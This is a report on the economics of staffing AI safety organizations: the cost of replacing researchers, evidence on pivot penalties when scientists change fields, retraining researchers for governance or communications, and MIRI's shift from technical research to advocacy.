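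An employer with thousands of applicants can still be unable to replace one researcher, because almost all of the applicants are junior and the employer would have to use its scarce supervision to train them. Sorting the applicants also takes time. According to the review, even the best methods of assessing candidates predict later performance only moderately well, and programs with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. These programs probably reject many good people more or less at random.

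### Why hiring quickly costs more per person

Suppose a research group has two senior researchers who can each spare 12 hours a week for supervision. A new junior researcher needs 8 hours a week for a year before working independently, so the group can train three people a year. If it hires six at once, each gets only 4 hours a week. If halving the supervision doubles the training time, all six become independent after two years, and the group has paid a total of 12 years of trainee salaries.

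If the group instead hires three people now and three a year later, each of them gets the full 8 hours. The first three are independent after one year and the other three after two, so nobody is ready later than if the group had hired all six at once. The group also pays for six years of training salaries instead of twelve.

If the group hires *n* people at once, training them takes *n*/3 years and costs *n* × *n*/3 years of salary. Three people cost 3 years of salary, six cost 12 and nine cost 27. Because the total rises with the square of the number hired, limited supervision is a reason to expect rising adjustment costs in research.

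The example is simplified. Junior researchers do useful work while they learn, which lowers the cost of growth at any speed. Senior researchers could spend more than 12 hours a week on supervision, but they would then do less of their own research, which may be the group's most valuable work. Some juniors will eventually become supervisors, so the group can grow faster later if it trains people well now. Losing a senior researcher would slow that growth.

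Some evidence suggests that there is no strict limit on how many people one manager can supervise. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that some OpenAI managers had 10 to 20 direct reports and that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. He also said that the Anthropic team was tripling every year. At that rate, about two-thirds of its members would have been there for less than a year, which would be impossible if each newcomer needed a day of a senior colleague's time every week.

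These teams may manage it by hiring people who need little supervision. Kidd said that once an organization reaches a certain size, it mainly considers whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others. A company with high pay and a strong reputation can find such people. A nonprofit with twelve staff may have to train them, and may then lose them to the company. The limit is probably real for small organizations but less strict for large ones.

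### How long it takes to become productive

Nobody appears to have measured how long people take to reach full productivity after starting a role in alignment research. The closest figures are opinions. The 2024 MATS study reported that a good engineer or scientist from another field could need six months or more to learn enough to be useful as an iterator, and that most people need years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully. MATS's own research phase lasted only ten weeks, so it preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there".

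The estimates of six months and several years may both be right, since someone can run experiments for a senior colleague long before they can decide which experiments to run. There are also exceptions, and Kidd mentioned Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who both became prominent in interpretability very young. The typical MATS fellow is 27, and about 15 percent of fellows already have a doctorate, so much of their training took place before they arrived.

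The cost of replacing a researcher depends heavily on how long the new one takes to become fully productive. If a new researcher works at half productivity for six months, the employer loses output worth about three months' pay, but if this lasts three years, the loss is eighteen months' pay. Three months' pay is close to the average cost of hiring a skilled worker in Switzerland, including recruitment. Eighteen months' pay is more than four times that average, not counting the time senior colleagues spend teaching. The claim that alignment researchers are unusually expensive to replace depends on the true loss being closer to eighteen months' pay, and for now this claim rests on interviews.

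An employer could in principle study training directly by recording how much supervision each new researcher received every month and when they first ran a project alone. It would be harder to agree on how good the projects were.

### Skills that belong to a field

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker asked why an employer would pay to train someone who could then leave. He distinguished between general skills, which are also useful to other employers, and specific skills, which are useful only to the present one. An employer who teaches general skills has to raise the worker's pay afterwards or lose the worker to a competitor. The employer gains nothing by paying for this training, so workers pay for it themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. Specific skills don't raise what the worker could earn elsewhere, so the employer can pay for them and benefit later, but it loses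 the investment if the worker leaves.

Some of an interpretability researcher's skills, such as programming and statistics, are general. Knowledge of how the employer's software works and which of its unpublished experiments failed is specific to that employer. Most of the researcher's other skills and knowledge are specific to the field.

When an experienced alignment researcher moves to another safety group, the field may lose much less than the employer does. Suppose the researcher's work is worth $15,000 a month to a nonprofit but only $13,500 a month at first to the new group, because the researcher has to learn new software. The nonprofit loses $15,000 a month of work and has to find a successor. The field loses only $1,500 a month, and only until the researcher has learned the software. The new group also no longer has to train someone for that post. If the researcher instead leaves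 for a job in online advertising, the field loses the whole $15,000 a month until somebody trains a replacement.

The nonprofit might hire a replacement from a third safety group, but that group would then have a vacancy. The vacancies end when some group trains a newcomer, rehires someone who had left the field, or leaves the position unfilled. An employer that counts only its own costs may therefore think it has replaced a researcher cheaply when another group will pay for most of the training.

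By Becker's reasoning, no single organization in a small field has much reason to spend a year teaching research taste to someone whom a competitor can then hire. Newcomers can pay for their own training by accepting low wages, but only if they have savings. A funder that cares about the whole field has a better reason to pay, because it benefits wherever the person goes. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund do support MATS, which reports that about 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. But funders can't easily buy the mentors' time, because most mentors have full-time research jobs elsewhere.

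After three years with a researcher, an employer also knows how good their judgment is and what they do when a project fails, which it can't learn from a newcomer's résumé. This knowledge doesn't help the employer assess anyone else. A reference passes some of it to another employer, which may be why references from known researchers are so valuable in this field.

### What happens when a worker dies unexpectedly

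Measuring how replaceable people are is difficult because those who leave a job usually differ from those who stay. A firm may have encouraged its worst employees to go, or the best may have left because the firm was failing. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying unexpected deaths, which have little to do with how well the worker or the firm was doing.

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to study about 34,000 worker deaths in firms with fewer than 30 employees. They left out workers who had been seriously ill in the previous five years, and compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died. If firms could replace people easily, they would hire a successor, and the death would not affect how much they wanted to keep everyone else.

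Firms did not easily replace workers who died. In the first year after a death, they made only 0.4 more hires on average than the comparison firms, and they took about two years to return to normal size. The people they hired were older and more experienced than their usual recruits. The remaining workers earned about €187 more in the first year, a rise of 0.7 percent, and became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, the coworkers' combined extra pay came to €4,241, or about 13 percent of the dead worker's annual earnings. Most of it went to people in the same occupation, who were presumably the closest substitutes.

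Jäger and colleagues then used an economic model to calculate how much replacing a worker would have to cost for firms to behave like this. Their main estimates were between 1.5 and 2.8 times the worker's annual pay. The estimate fell to 65 percent of annual pay if part of the rise in earnings came from longer hours. Even this is far above the weeks or months of pay that employers usually report in surveys. One reason may be that surveys miss some of the delay before a new worker is as useful as the old one, and the risk that the new worker is unsuitable.

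At 65 percent of annual pay, replacing the technician in the earlier example would cost about $68,000 instead of $20,000, and the break-even slump would lengthen from 25 weeks to about 73.

The exact multiple is uncertain because it depends on assumptions that the data can't settle, such as how strongly customers respond to a firm's prices. When the economists tried a value that better fitted other evidence on German firms, the estimated replacement cost was 440 percent of annual pay, but the model also implied that new workers earned minus €63,000 a year. A simpler calculation doesn't need the model. Over five years, firms paid each remaining worker about €534 more and gained 0.022 extra years of work from each. They therefore paid about €24,300 for each extra year of work, which is close to a year's pay, on top of the normal wage.

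In the study, the estimated replacement cost was about twice as high where few people nearby did the same kind of work, although the difference in coworkers' pay behind this estimate could be due to chance. Coworkers' pay also rose at least as much after a death in areas with high unemployment as it did elsewhere, even though hiring should have been easier there. This may be because a larger pool of applicants takes more effort to search, as the fellowship programs report.

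When a manager or a highly specialized worker died, the pay of coworkers in other occupations tended to fall. These estimates are imprecise, but they fit the idea that some people make their colleagues more productive. If a research group loses its only experienced interpretability researcher, the engineers who built tools for that person may have much less to do.

The German figures offer little evidence that fast hiring is disproportionately expensive. In the model, doubling the rate of hiring raised the cost of one more hire by only about 4 percent, whereas in the supervision example it doubles the average cost. Most of the German workers had probably learned their occupation through a standard apprenticeship, so new hires did not need years with a particular colleague. The steep rise in cost that MATS's interviewees described may still be real, but it can't be inferred from ordinary firms.

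### What a research team loses, and what a field loses

Star scientists are a closer comparison for senior alignment researchers. Azoulay and colleagues identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and followed the medical school faculty who had written papers with them. Compared with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had not died, these collaborators published 5 to 8 percent less after the death, with each paper weighted by how often its journal was cited. The fall became clear only after three or four years, and output did not recover.

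Azoulay and colleagues found that when a scientist died, the collaborators whose research topics were closest to the scientist's lost about 12 percent of their output. It made little difference whether they had been close or casual collaborators, whether they had worked at the same institution, or whether the scientist had been well connected to the main American funder of medical research. If the problem had been the loss of help with the work, close and recent collaborators should have suffered most, and the effect should have faded as they found new partners. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas. This is consistent with a loss of tacit knowledge, but the study did not measure that directly, and it covered established faculty, not the students whom a senior scientist trains.

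In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later found a different result for whole fields. They studied the research areas in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in those areas, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 9 percent more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers before the death, so the increase made up for the decrease within five years.

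The newcomers mostly came from other areas, worked on the field's main questions, and drew on more recent ideas from outside it. They were also especially likely to write highly cited papers. Outsiders appeared reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still active, but eminent scientists did not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. A specialist who is almost irreplaceable to their team can therefore also slow progress in their field.

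A planned departure should damage the team less than a death. A researcher who leaves can hand over their work and answer questions afterwards, and one who joins another safety group can still share ideas with former colleagues. But alignment may not recover from losing a researcher as easily as an area of medicine does. American medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty, many of whom can move into a neighboring area that has lost its leader. Technical AI safety has perhaps 600 full-time researchers. Many more people work in machine learning and could in principle replace them, but they would need to learn the field first, and they would compete for the same few supervisors.

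## What is lost when researchers change to a different kind of work

An organization that wants fewer alignment researchers and more governance staff could ask some of its researchers to move into governance. It would avoid severance pay and a hiring search, and it would keep colleagues whose judgment it already knows. But a researcher who moves to policy work no longer uses many skills that took years to build, and lacks some that the new job needs. Nobody appears to have measured how much people lose when they move between technical, governance and communications work. The closest evidence comes from scientists who changed topics but remained scientists.

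### How impact falls with distance

Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work, using millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals that the author's earlier papers had cited. For patents, they compared the technology classes of the cited patents. If *x* lists how often the earlier papers cited each journal, and *y* does the same for the new paper, then

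pivot size = 1 − (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|).

The fraction is called cosine similarity. It equals 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if it cites none of them. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers contain 60 references to journal A and 40 to journal B, and the new paper contains 20 to B and 20 to C. The similarity is 0.39, so the pivot size is 0.61.

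Hill and colleagues found a pivot penalty, meaning that the impact of new research falls as it moves further from the researcher's earlier work. They counted a paper as high impact if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 percent were high impact, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. For patents, the rate fell from 8.0 to 3.8 percent. The penalty appeared in nearly every field of science and area of patenting they examined, and it has grown over the past five decades.

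Hill and colleagues still found the penalty when they compared papers by the same person, so the cause is probably not just that weaker scientists change topic more often. The penalty also appeared at every career stage, among more and less productive researchers, with and without funding, and among people who moved with new collaborators.

Another possibility is that people change topic when their old work is going badly, and would have done badly even if they had stayed. To test this, Hill and colleagues looked for events that gave researchers an outside reason to move. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had built on it may have to find something else to work on. These scientists moved further from their earlier work than similar scientists whose sources had not been retracted, and the impact of their work fell. The COVID-19 pandemic also drew researchers toward a new topic.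 Papers about COVID-19 were cited heavily on average, but those whose authors had moved furthest did worse.

The pandemic result also shows that a move can be worthwhile despite the penalty if the new topic is important enough. If the whole gap between 7.4 and 2.2 percent were caused by moving, a high-impact paper on the new topic would have to be worth about 3.4 times as much as one on the old topic for the largest pivots to be worthwhile. A director who thinks governance work is ten times as valuable as interpretability could accept a penalty that large, but one who thinks it is twice as valuable could not.

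An expert who evaluated the study for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes evaluations of research outside the journal system, praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also thought that the timing of rewards or changes in what editors want to publish might explain part of the result, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots. A researcher who starts citing different journals about the same subject appears to have moved, and the measure may miss a change of subject within a broad journal such as *Nature*.

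Other research on scientists' careers also suggests, with some qualifications, that researchers lose something when they change topic. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that a researcher's papers had about 26 percent more impact in periods when the researcher was one standard deviation more specialized. The advantage was smaller for experienced researchers but never disappeared. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive tenth of scientists changed topic less often than other scientists in the first 12 years of their careers and more often after that. Successful scientists may be freer to change topic, so this doesn't show that changing topic made them productive.

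### Leaving a field and entering one

A researcher who changes field loses the use of old knowledge and lacks knowledge of the new field. PhD applicants help to separate these two effects because they have little old knowledge to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who wanted to change discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions, and that those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Part of the pivot penalty therefore seems to come from not yet knowing the new field, or from a poor fit with it.

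Part of the penalty for changing fields comes from lacking knowledge of the new field, and employers can supply some of that knowledge through training. If the penalty came only from abandoning old expertise, training in the new field would not reduce it.

An applicant's disadvantage was about three-quarters smaller if one of their recommenders published in the new discipline. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and a scientist who already knows someone in the new field may be better prepared for it. AI safety employers also rely on references from people they know in their own field. A researcher whose references all come from interpretability may therefore look risky to a policy organization, even if they would do the job well.

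### What it costs to persuade a scientist to move

Scientists may also not want to change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to persuade them. Scientists propose their own projects for many NIH grants, but the agency also invites applications on particular topics, such as pediatric brain tumors, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each call. Some scientists could apply with hardly any change to their plans, while others would have to take up something unfamiliar.

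Myers scored how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier publications. For two documents *a* and *b*, the score is

Sim(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁ₐ*w*₁ᵦ + *w*₂ₐ*w*₂ᵦ + … ,

with one term for every topic. Here *w*₁ₐ is the weight of topic 1 in document *a*, and so on. A topic's weight is higher if the document mentions it often and lower if it is common everywhere. Two papers that both discuss dengue virus therefore score higher than two that both discuss cells.

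Myers examined more than 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, covering about 140,000 potential applicants. About one pair in 1,800 led to an application. He then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with the money on offer and with the similarity between the scientist's work and the call. The ratio of the two effects gives the amount of money needed to make up for a given loss of similarity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra $1 million raises the chance of applying as much as 5 extra points of similarity. A scientist whose work is 10 points less similar to the call than a colleague's would then need $2 million more to be equally likely to apply.

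A larger sum also attracts more competitors, which makes each scientist less keen to apply. To allow for this, Myers predicted how many competitors each scientist should expect, based on how closely other people's work matched the call.

Similarity mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The article itself concludes that even a small change of topic requires substantial funding.

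A year earlier, Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would expect about $4 million in research funding in return for changing their research by 30 percent, a common amount of change in his data. The estimate is best treated as provisional because it predates the published article. Research funding pays for staff and equipment, so the figure is not the raise a researcher would demand from an employer.

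The moves in this data were small compared with a move from interpretability to legislation. Myers illustrated them with typical next projects after a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. His three examples were all still in virology: a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

Such moves are expensive because a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000, scientists' knowledge is specialized, and scientists have preferences about what they study. AI safety research needs little laboratory equipment, which is a good reason not to apply the $4 million figure to alignment researchers. Specialized knowledge and preferences do apply to them, but Myers's estimate combines all three costs and doesn't separate them.

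Myers compared grant applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners moved toward the requested topic and published more, but both effects faded after four to five years. An employer has more control than a funder because it can change someone's job permanently. But a researcher who never wanted the new job can resign and return to research elsewhere, and the employer then loses what it spent on retraining.

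More encouragingly, the published article also reports that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for it. An AI safety organization that asks for volunteers might benefit in a similar way if the volunteers are unusually suited to the new work. But they might instead be the people whose research is going worst, so the directors would need to find out which is the case.

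### What neither study covers

Hill and colleagues can track a chemist who moves into biology because the chemist keeps publishing papers. A researcher who joins a senator's staff usually stops publishing and drops out of the data. If that researcher then persuades the senator to strengthen a testing requirement, the effect doesn't appear in citation counts. Myers's estimates don't cover such moves either, because his applicants were all proposing more research.

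The penalty for leaving research depends on the particular post, and it is not necessarily larger than the penalty for changing research fields. Researchers who leave may lose more of the value of their field-specific skills, most of which go unused. But a scientist who enters a new research field competes with specialists who know it better, while a researcher who joins a policy office may be the only person there who has trained a language model. Neither study gives a percentage for the loss from leaving research.

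### What governance work requires

Governance work depends on knowing how institutions reach decisions. In the US Congress, for example, one law usually authorizes a program and a separate law provides the money. A researcher who helps pass a law creating an office to test AI systems may later discover that the office has no budget. After a law passes, a federal agency often writes the detailed rules and invites comments on a draft. Even excellent technical advice may have no effect if it arrives after the comment period has closed.

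A researcher can learn these procedures from books and courses within months. It takes longer to learn which member of a committee's staff will actually write the text, or what an official means by "we'll take a look at that". Much of this is tacit knowledge, like the judgment that junior researchers learn from senior ones.

Political relationships are also valuable in themselves. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator generated 24 percent less revenue after that senator left office. Their knowledge of procedure had not changed, so the drop must have come mostly from losing the connection. Revenue is an imperfect measure of influence, since clients may pay for access that achieves little. But the result suggests that a researcher with a perfect understanding of Congress would still lack much of what an experienced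 lobbyist offers.

A policy specialist's skills can also lose value quickly. An organization that hires someone for their contacts in one party may need different contacts after the next election. Policy specialists can then become expensive to keep for the same reasons as researchers.

Location can rule out a job change that would otherwise make sense. A researcher in Berkeley who takes a job dealing with Congress will probably have to move to Washington, and an employer can pay the moving costs but can't find the researcher's partner an equally good job there. Some governance work doesn't require relocating. Researchers can write reports from anywhere, and California's legislature, which passed its own law on advanced AI in 2025, is less than two hours' drive from Berkeley.

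Citizenship requirements are harder to overcome, because training doesn't shorten the wait for permanent residence or citizenship. Most civilian jobs in the US federal government are open only to citizens, and so are nearly all security clearances. An immigrant usually has to be a permanent resident for five years before applying for citizenship, and many researchers on work visas don't yet have permanent residence. Nonprofits and think tanks can employ them in governance roles, but a visa may cover only the job for which the employer obtained it.

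Researchers who move into governance do bring useful technical knowledge. Suppose a bill covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Someone who has worked with AI models knows that developers can also make them more capable after training, for example by letting them use more computing power on each answer, so the limit might miss a dangerous model. A policy specialist could learn this from a briefing but may not know to ask about it.

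### A shorter move: technical governance

Some governance problems are mainly technical. If governments agreed, for example, that nobody may train a model above a certain size without permission, inspectors would need a way to check how a data center has used its chips, preferably without seeing the company's software or the model itself. Researchers who work on verifying compute use estimate what a training run requires, decide what records would reveal one, and look for ways a company could hide one.

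An alignment researcher who has trained large models already knows much of this, but would still have to learn about hardware security, how inspections work under other agreements, and what governments would accept. The researcher could still write technical papers, which colleagues could judge by familiar standards. Designing evaluations for a government agency is similar. In 2024 the US government appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, where his work included designing tests of advanced models.

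His appointment is weak evidence about ordinary researchers, because few have his reputation. But the pivot penalty is a reason to expect that moving to technical governance is easier than moving to lobbying, because technical governance is still research and is closer to the researcher's earlier work. An interpretability specialist who studies how models represent concepts may be further from technical governance than someone who has managed large training runs, even though both are technical staff.

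### What communications work requires

Researchers often find it hard to explain their work to non-specialists because they can't easily imagine not knowing what they know. Elizabeth Newton demonstrated the general problem in her 1990 Stanford dissertation. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table for a listener to identify. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognize half the songs, but listeners recognized only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, which made it hard for them to imagine hearing only the knocking.

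When a researcher tells a journalist that a model "generalized a misaligned objective", the researcher has a precise idea in mind, but the journalist may not understand the phrase. Practice with honest readers can help. The researcher can write a 700-word article, ask five people outside the field what it claims, and rewrite whatever they misunderstood.

Communications work also requires news judgment, speed and relationships with editors. A researcher who wants to check two more papers before answering a journalist will miss the journalist's deadline. Researchers learn to state every qualification, while a good press officer knows which ones the audience needs. But a media specialist who doesn't understand the research may drop a qualification that matters, and one exaggerated claim about an experiment can damage the organization's reputation for years.

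Some technical researchers reach large audiences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has moved away from technical research, wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Yudkowsky had been writing for general readers for nearly two decades, so the book's success is weak evidence of how well a researcher without that practice would do.

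### Comparing the moves

People can also move toward technical work. A lawyer who wants to do interpretability research has to learn programming, statistics and machine learning before starting to develop research taste, the judgment that takes researchers years to acquire. MATS estimated that a good engineer or scientist needs six months or more to become useful on experiments, and a lawyer would presumably need longer. Programming may become less of an obstacle if AI systems take over more of the routine experiments, as MATS's interviewees expected, but the lawyer would still need research taste.

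Researchers who move into policy therefore probably become useful sooner than policy specialists who move into research. A researcher can help a policy team in the first week by explaining what current models can do, while still learning how Congress works. A policy specialist who joins an interpretability team can contribute much less until they learn the basics, unless their job is to manage the team or connect its results to regulation.

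Governance and communications are closer to each other, because both involve persuading people outside the field. But a private memo to a legislator's adviser should contain exact legal wording, which a television interview can't include. A communications specialist who moves into governance has to learn law and procedure, and a governance specialist who moves into communications may have to get used to saying things in public that used to stay private.

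| Move | What carries over | What the person must learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical to technical governance | Knowledge of training and testing models; research methods | Hardware security, inspection methods, what governments will accept | Indirect: Hill and colleagues find smaller losses for shorter moves within research |
| Technical to other governance | Knowledge of what models can do; credibility on technical questions | Law, procedure and political judgment; the person may also need contacts, a new location or citizenship | No direct measurement; the lobbying study shows that contacts matter |
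| Technical to communications | Accuracy; authority as a source | Writing and speaking for non-specialists, news judgment, media contacts | No direct measurement; a few prominent examples |
| Governance to technical | Knowledge of which results regulators could use | Programming, statistics, machine learning, research taste | Employers' estimates for people who already have technical training |
| Communications to technical | Clear writing; knowledge of what outsiders misunderstand | The same technical skills, usually from the beginning | As above |
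| Governance to communications | Knowledge of policy debates; experience of persuasion | Broadcasting, journalism, writing for a general audience | None found |
| Communications to governance | Clear writing; knowledge of public opinion | Law, procedure, negotiation, political contacts | None found |

### Can experienced professionals learn the context in weeks?

Hiring a policy or media specialist avoids most of the learning in the second and third rows, but the specialist then has to learn about AI safety. People disagree about how long this takes. In a small set of interviews, several senior staff at AI safety organizations said that a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks for most non-research roles. Professional judgment and outside relationships take years and sometimes decades to build. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal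 with outside institutions. That person learned the context within weeks and, according to the interviewee, made a very large difference.

If this is right, it strongly favors hiring specialists, because they lack only the part that people can learn quickly. But the evidence is thin, consisting of only eight conversations or written replies, mostly from organizations that work on governance or building up the field, and few from technical groups. The interviews focused on operations, organization building and research management, so they are only indirect evidence about lobbying or press work. A single successful hire shows that fast learning is possible, but not how often it happens. The interviewees also disagreed about people who manage researchers. One thought that a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought that seniority mattered more.

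Someone who had run a small AI safety group publicly doubted the claim. He thought weeks would be enough only with a lot of individual mentoring, which he suspected nobody provided, and that people who believed otherwise had low standards. People in the field have very different views of how AI might cause harm and what would prevent it. A newcomer can reduce these views to a few bullet points and mistake this for understanding them, as he said he had done himself. He thought an accountant may not need this understanding, but that the organization should then be careful about promoting the accountant into a role that involves strategy. He also noted that his management experience was limited.

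Much of this disagreement is about what counts as knowing enough. Suppose a lobbyist works for an organization that wants companies to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. After a few weeks of briefings, the lobbyist can explain the proposal accurately and answer common objections. A senator's adviser then offers to support it if the tests apply only to models that companies sell to the public. If the organization mainly worries about what companies do with powerful models internally, before any release, this compromise gives away most of what it wanted, but a lobbyist who has learned only the proposal may accept it.

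A few weeks may well be enough for the briefings but are much less likely to be enough for the negotiation. The organization can reduce the risk by having an experienced colleague available whenever such a question comes up, but that colleague's time is then part of the cost of the hire. It could also test the claim. After six weeks, a new hire and an experienced colleague could each write a response to the same difficult case, and a third person could compare the two without knowing who wrote which.

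### Choosing between retraining and hiring

The hypothetical nonprofit with eight interpretability researchers wants to fill four governance posts. Its directors can't choose people based on the title "governance specialist" alone, because the posts may require very different things. For each post, they should identify the part of the job that takes longest to learn and look for someone who already knows it.

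A current researcher who wants the job is probably the best candidate for a post that involves working out how to verify limits on training, because the technical skills take longest to learn. For a post that involves persuading congressional staff, political experience takes longest to acquire, so the nonprofit should probably hire someone from Washington. The same reasoning favors an experienced press officer for a media post. The researchers can still speak to journalists about their own work and check what the press officer writes before it goes out.

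A researcher and a policy specialist can also share the work, so that neither has to learn all of the other's job. For example, the specialist could draft an amendment while the researcher checks whether companies could evade it. If this takes the researcher four hours a week, the nonprofit loses about a tenth of a research post, whereas it would lose the whole post if the researcher moved to governance. This is harder for an organization with twelve staff than for one with a hundred, because a lone specialist in a small research group has nobody to learn from and may feel isolated.

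The nonprofit may also be bad at choosing specialists. Researchers can recognize a weak interpretability paper but may be impressed by a lobbyist who only sounds well connected. They could ask someone with a good record in policy to interview candidates or judge a sample memo. This costs little compared with a bad hire, and would also help show whether a researcher who wants to move has any aptitude for the job.

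The loss also depends on which researcher moves. Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty at every career stage, so choosing a senior researcher does not avoid it, even though productive scientists change topic more often later in their careers. A senior researcher's departure also deprives junior colleagues of supervision they need. Moving a junior researcher leaves a smaller gap, but gives the policy team someone with less technical authority.

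Retraining preserves only part of the saving that justifies labor hoarding. If the nonprofit later restarts its interpretability program, a researcher who moved to governance will still be on the payroll and know the organization. But after three years in policy, that person may never have used the newest methods and may no longer want to do research.

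## How AI safety organizations have changed their staffing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, faced a similar choice to the hypothetical nonprofit with eight interpretability researchers. It worked on technical alignment research for most of two decades, lost confidence in that research, and now works mainly on communications and governance. Its leaders have written unusually frankly about the change, so we can compare what happened with what the theory of adjustment costs implies.

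The theory predicts that such an employer will respond slowly when its needs change, and may then change many posts at once. It also predicts that the number of people who join and leave will be much larger than the net change in headcount.

### MIRI loses confidence in its research

In 2017 MIRI began a research program that aimed, in part, to find a basis for advanced AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning methods. It kept most of this work private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the program had "largely failed" and that he and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

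He stopped partly because he thought alignment researchers had to succeed before anyone built AI as capable as people. He therefore considered a project that moved too slowly worth abandoning, even if it might eventually have worked.

Some of the staff who had worked on the program left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them best. Some stayed and tried to rescue the program, and others moved to different experiments within MIRI. Its leaders had not decided what should replace the program, but the three possibilities they listed were all forms of alignment research.

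MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022, so it did not keep its whole staff while it waited for a better idea. The fall probably overstates how many people left, because the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of the city during the pandemic.

### The turn to communications and governance

MIRI changed both its leader and its strategy in 2023. Its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, took over as leader on a trial basis in February, and MIRI made the change official in June. Soares, whom he replaced, became president. In MIRI's announcement that October, Soares wrote that morale had been low for years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. Growing public awareness of AI had since opened political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

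MIRI's new priority was to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It hired Gretta Duleba to manage communications and Lisa Thiergart to manage research. Duleba had led large software teams at Google and then worked as a relationship counselor, so MIRI seems to have cared more about management experience than media experience.

MIRI took most of 2024 to build its new teams. A reader complained that Vermeer's *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* gave barely any details of MIRI's work that year. A member of the communications team replied that much of its energy had gone into "revving up", which included hiring, setting up teams and moving to a larger office. MIRI spent less than it expected in 2024, and its 2025 forecast was uncertain mainly because it didn't know how many people it could hire.

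| Year | MIRI's spending | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million, the highest of 2019–2024 | Largest team; leaders give up on the 2017 program in December |
| 2022 | $5.4 million, the lowest of 2019–2024 | Smaller research program; no settled new strategy |
| 2024 | About $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring and training for communications and governance |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million (projected) | Bestselling book; about seven communications staff |
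| 2026 | About $8 million (budgeted) | Further hiring planned |

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In December MIRI reported that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had brought in. By then the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. A separate governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of AI more capable than people. MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research.

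The book came out almost five years after Soares admitted that the research had failed, and more than two years after MIRI chose its new strategy.

### The Agent Foundations team leaves

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how reasoning systems make decisions. One of its questions is whether an AI system that could rewrite itself would keep the properties that make it safe. The work has little in common with writing for the public or advising legislators.

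Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and backed MIRI's Agent Foundations team, but as AI advanced they increasingly doubted that its work would produce significant results in time. In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team, including the researcher Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own money while MIRI handled its administration, but concluded that "parting ways made the most sense".

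Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team he was on. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The process that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs later took more of it.

If "much" means half, MIRI lost about three months of Demski's work before he left, and its accounts would record this as ordinary salary. His colleagues may have lost as much time, or hardly any. A quicker decision would have taken up less research time but left less time to look for alternatives.

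Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue roughly what he was doing. Their advice fits the evidence on the pivot penalty, since he had spent years on a kind of theory that few people understand. He also wanted to work more openly. MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he thought it slowed research by cutting off feedback.

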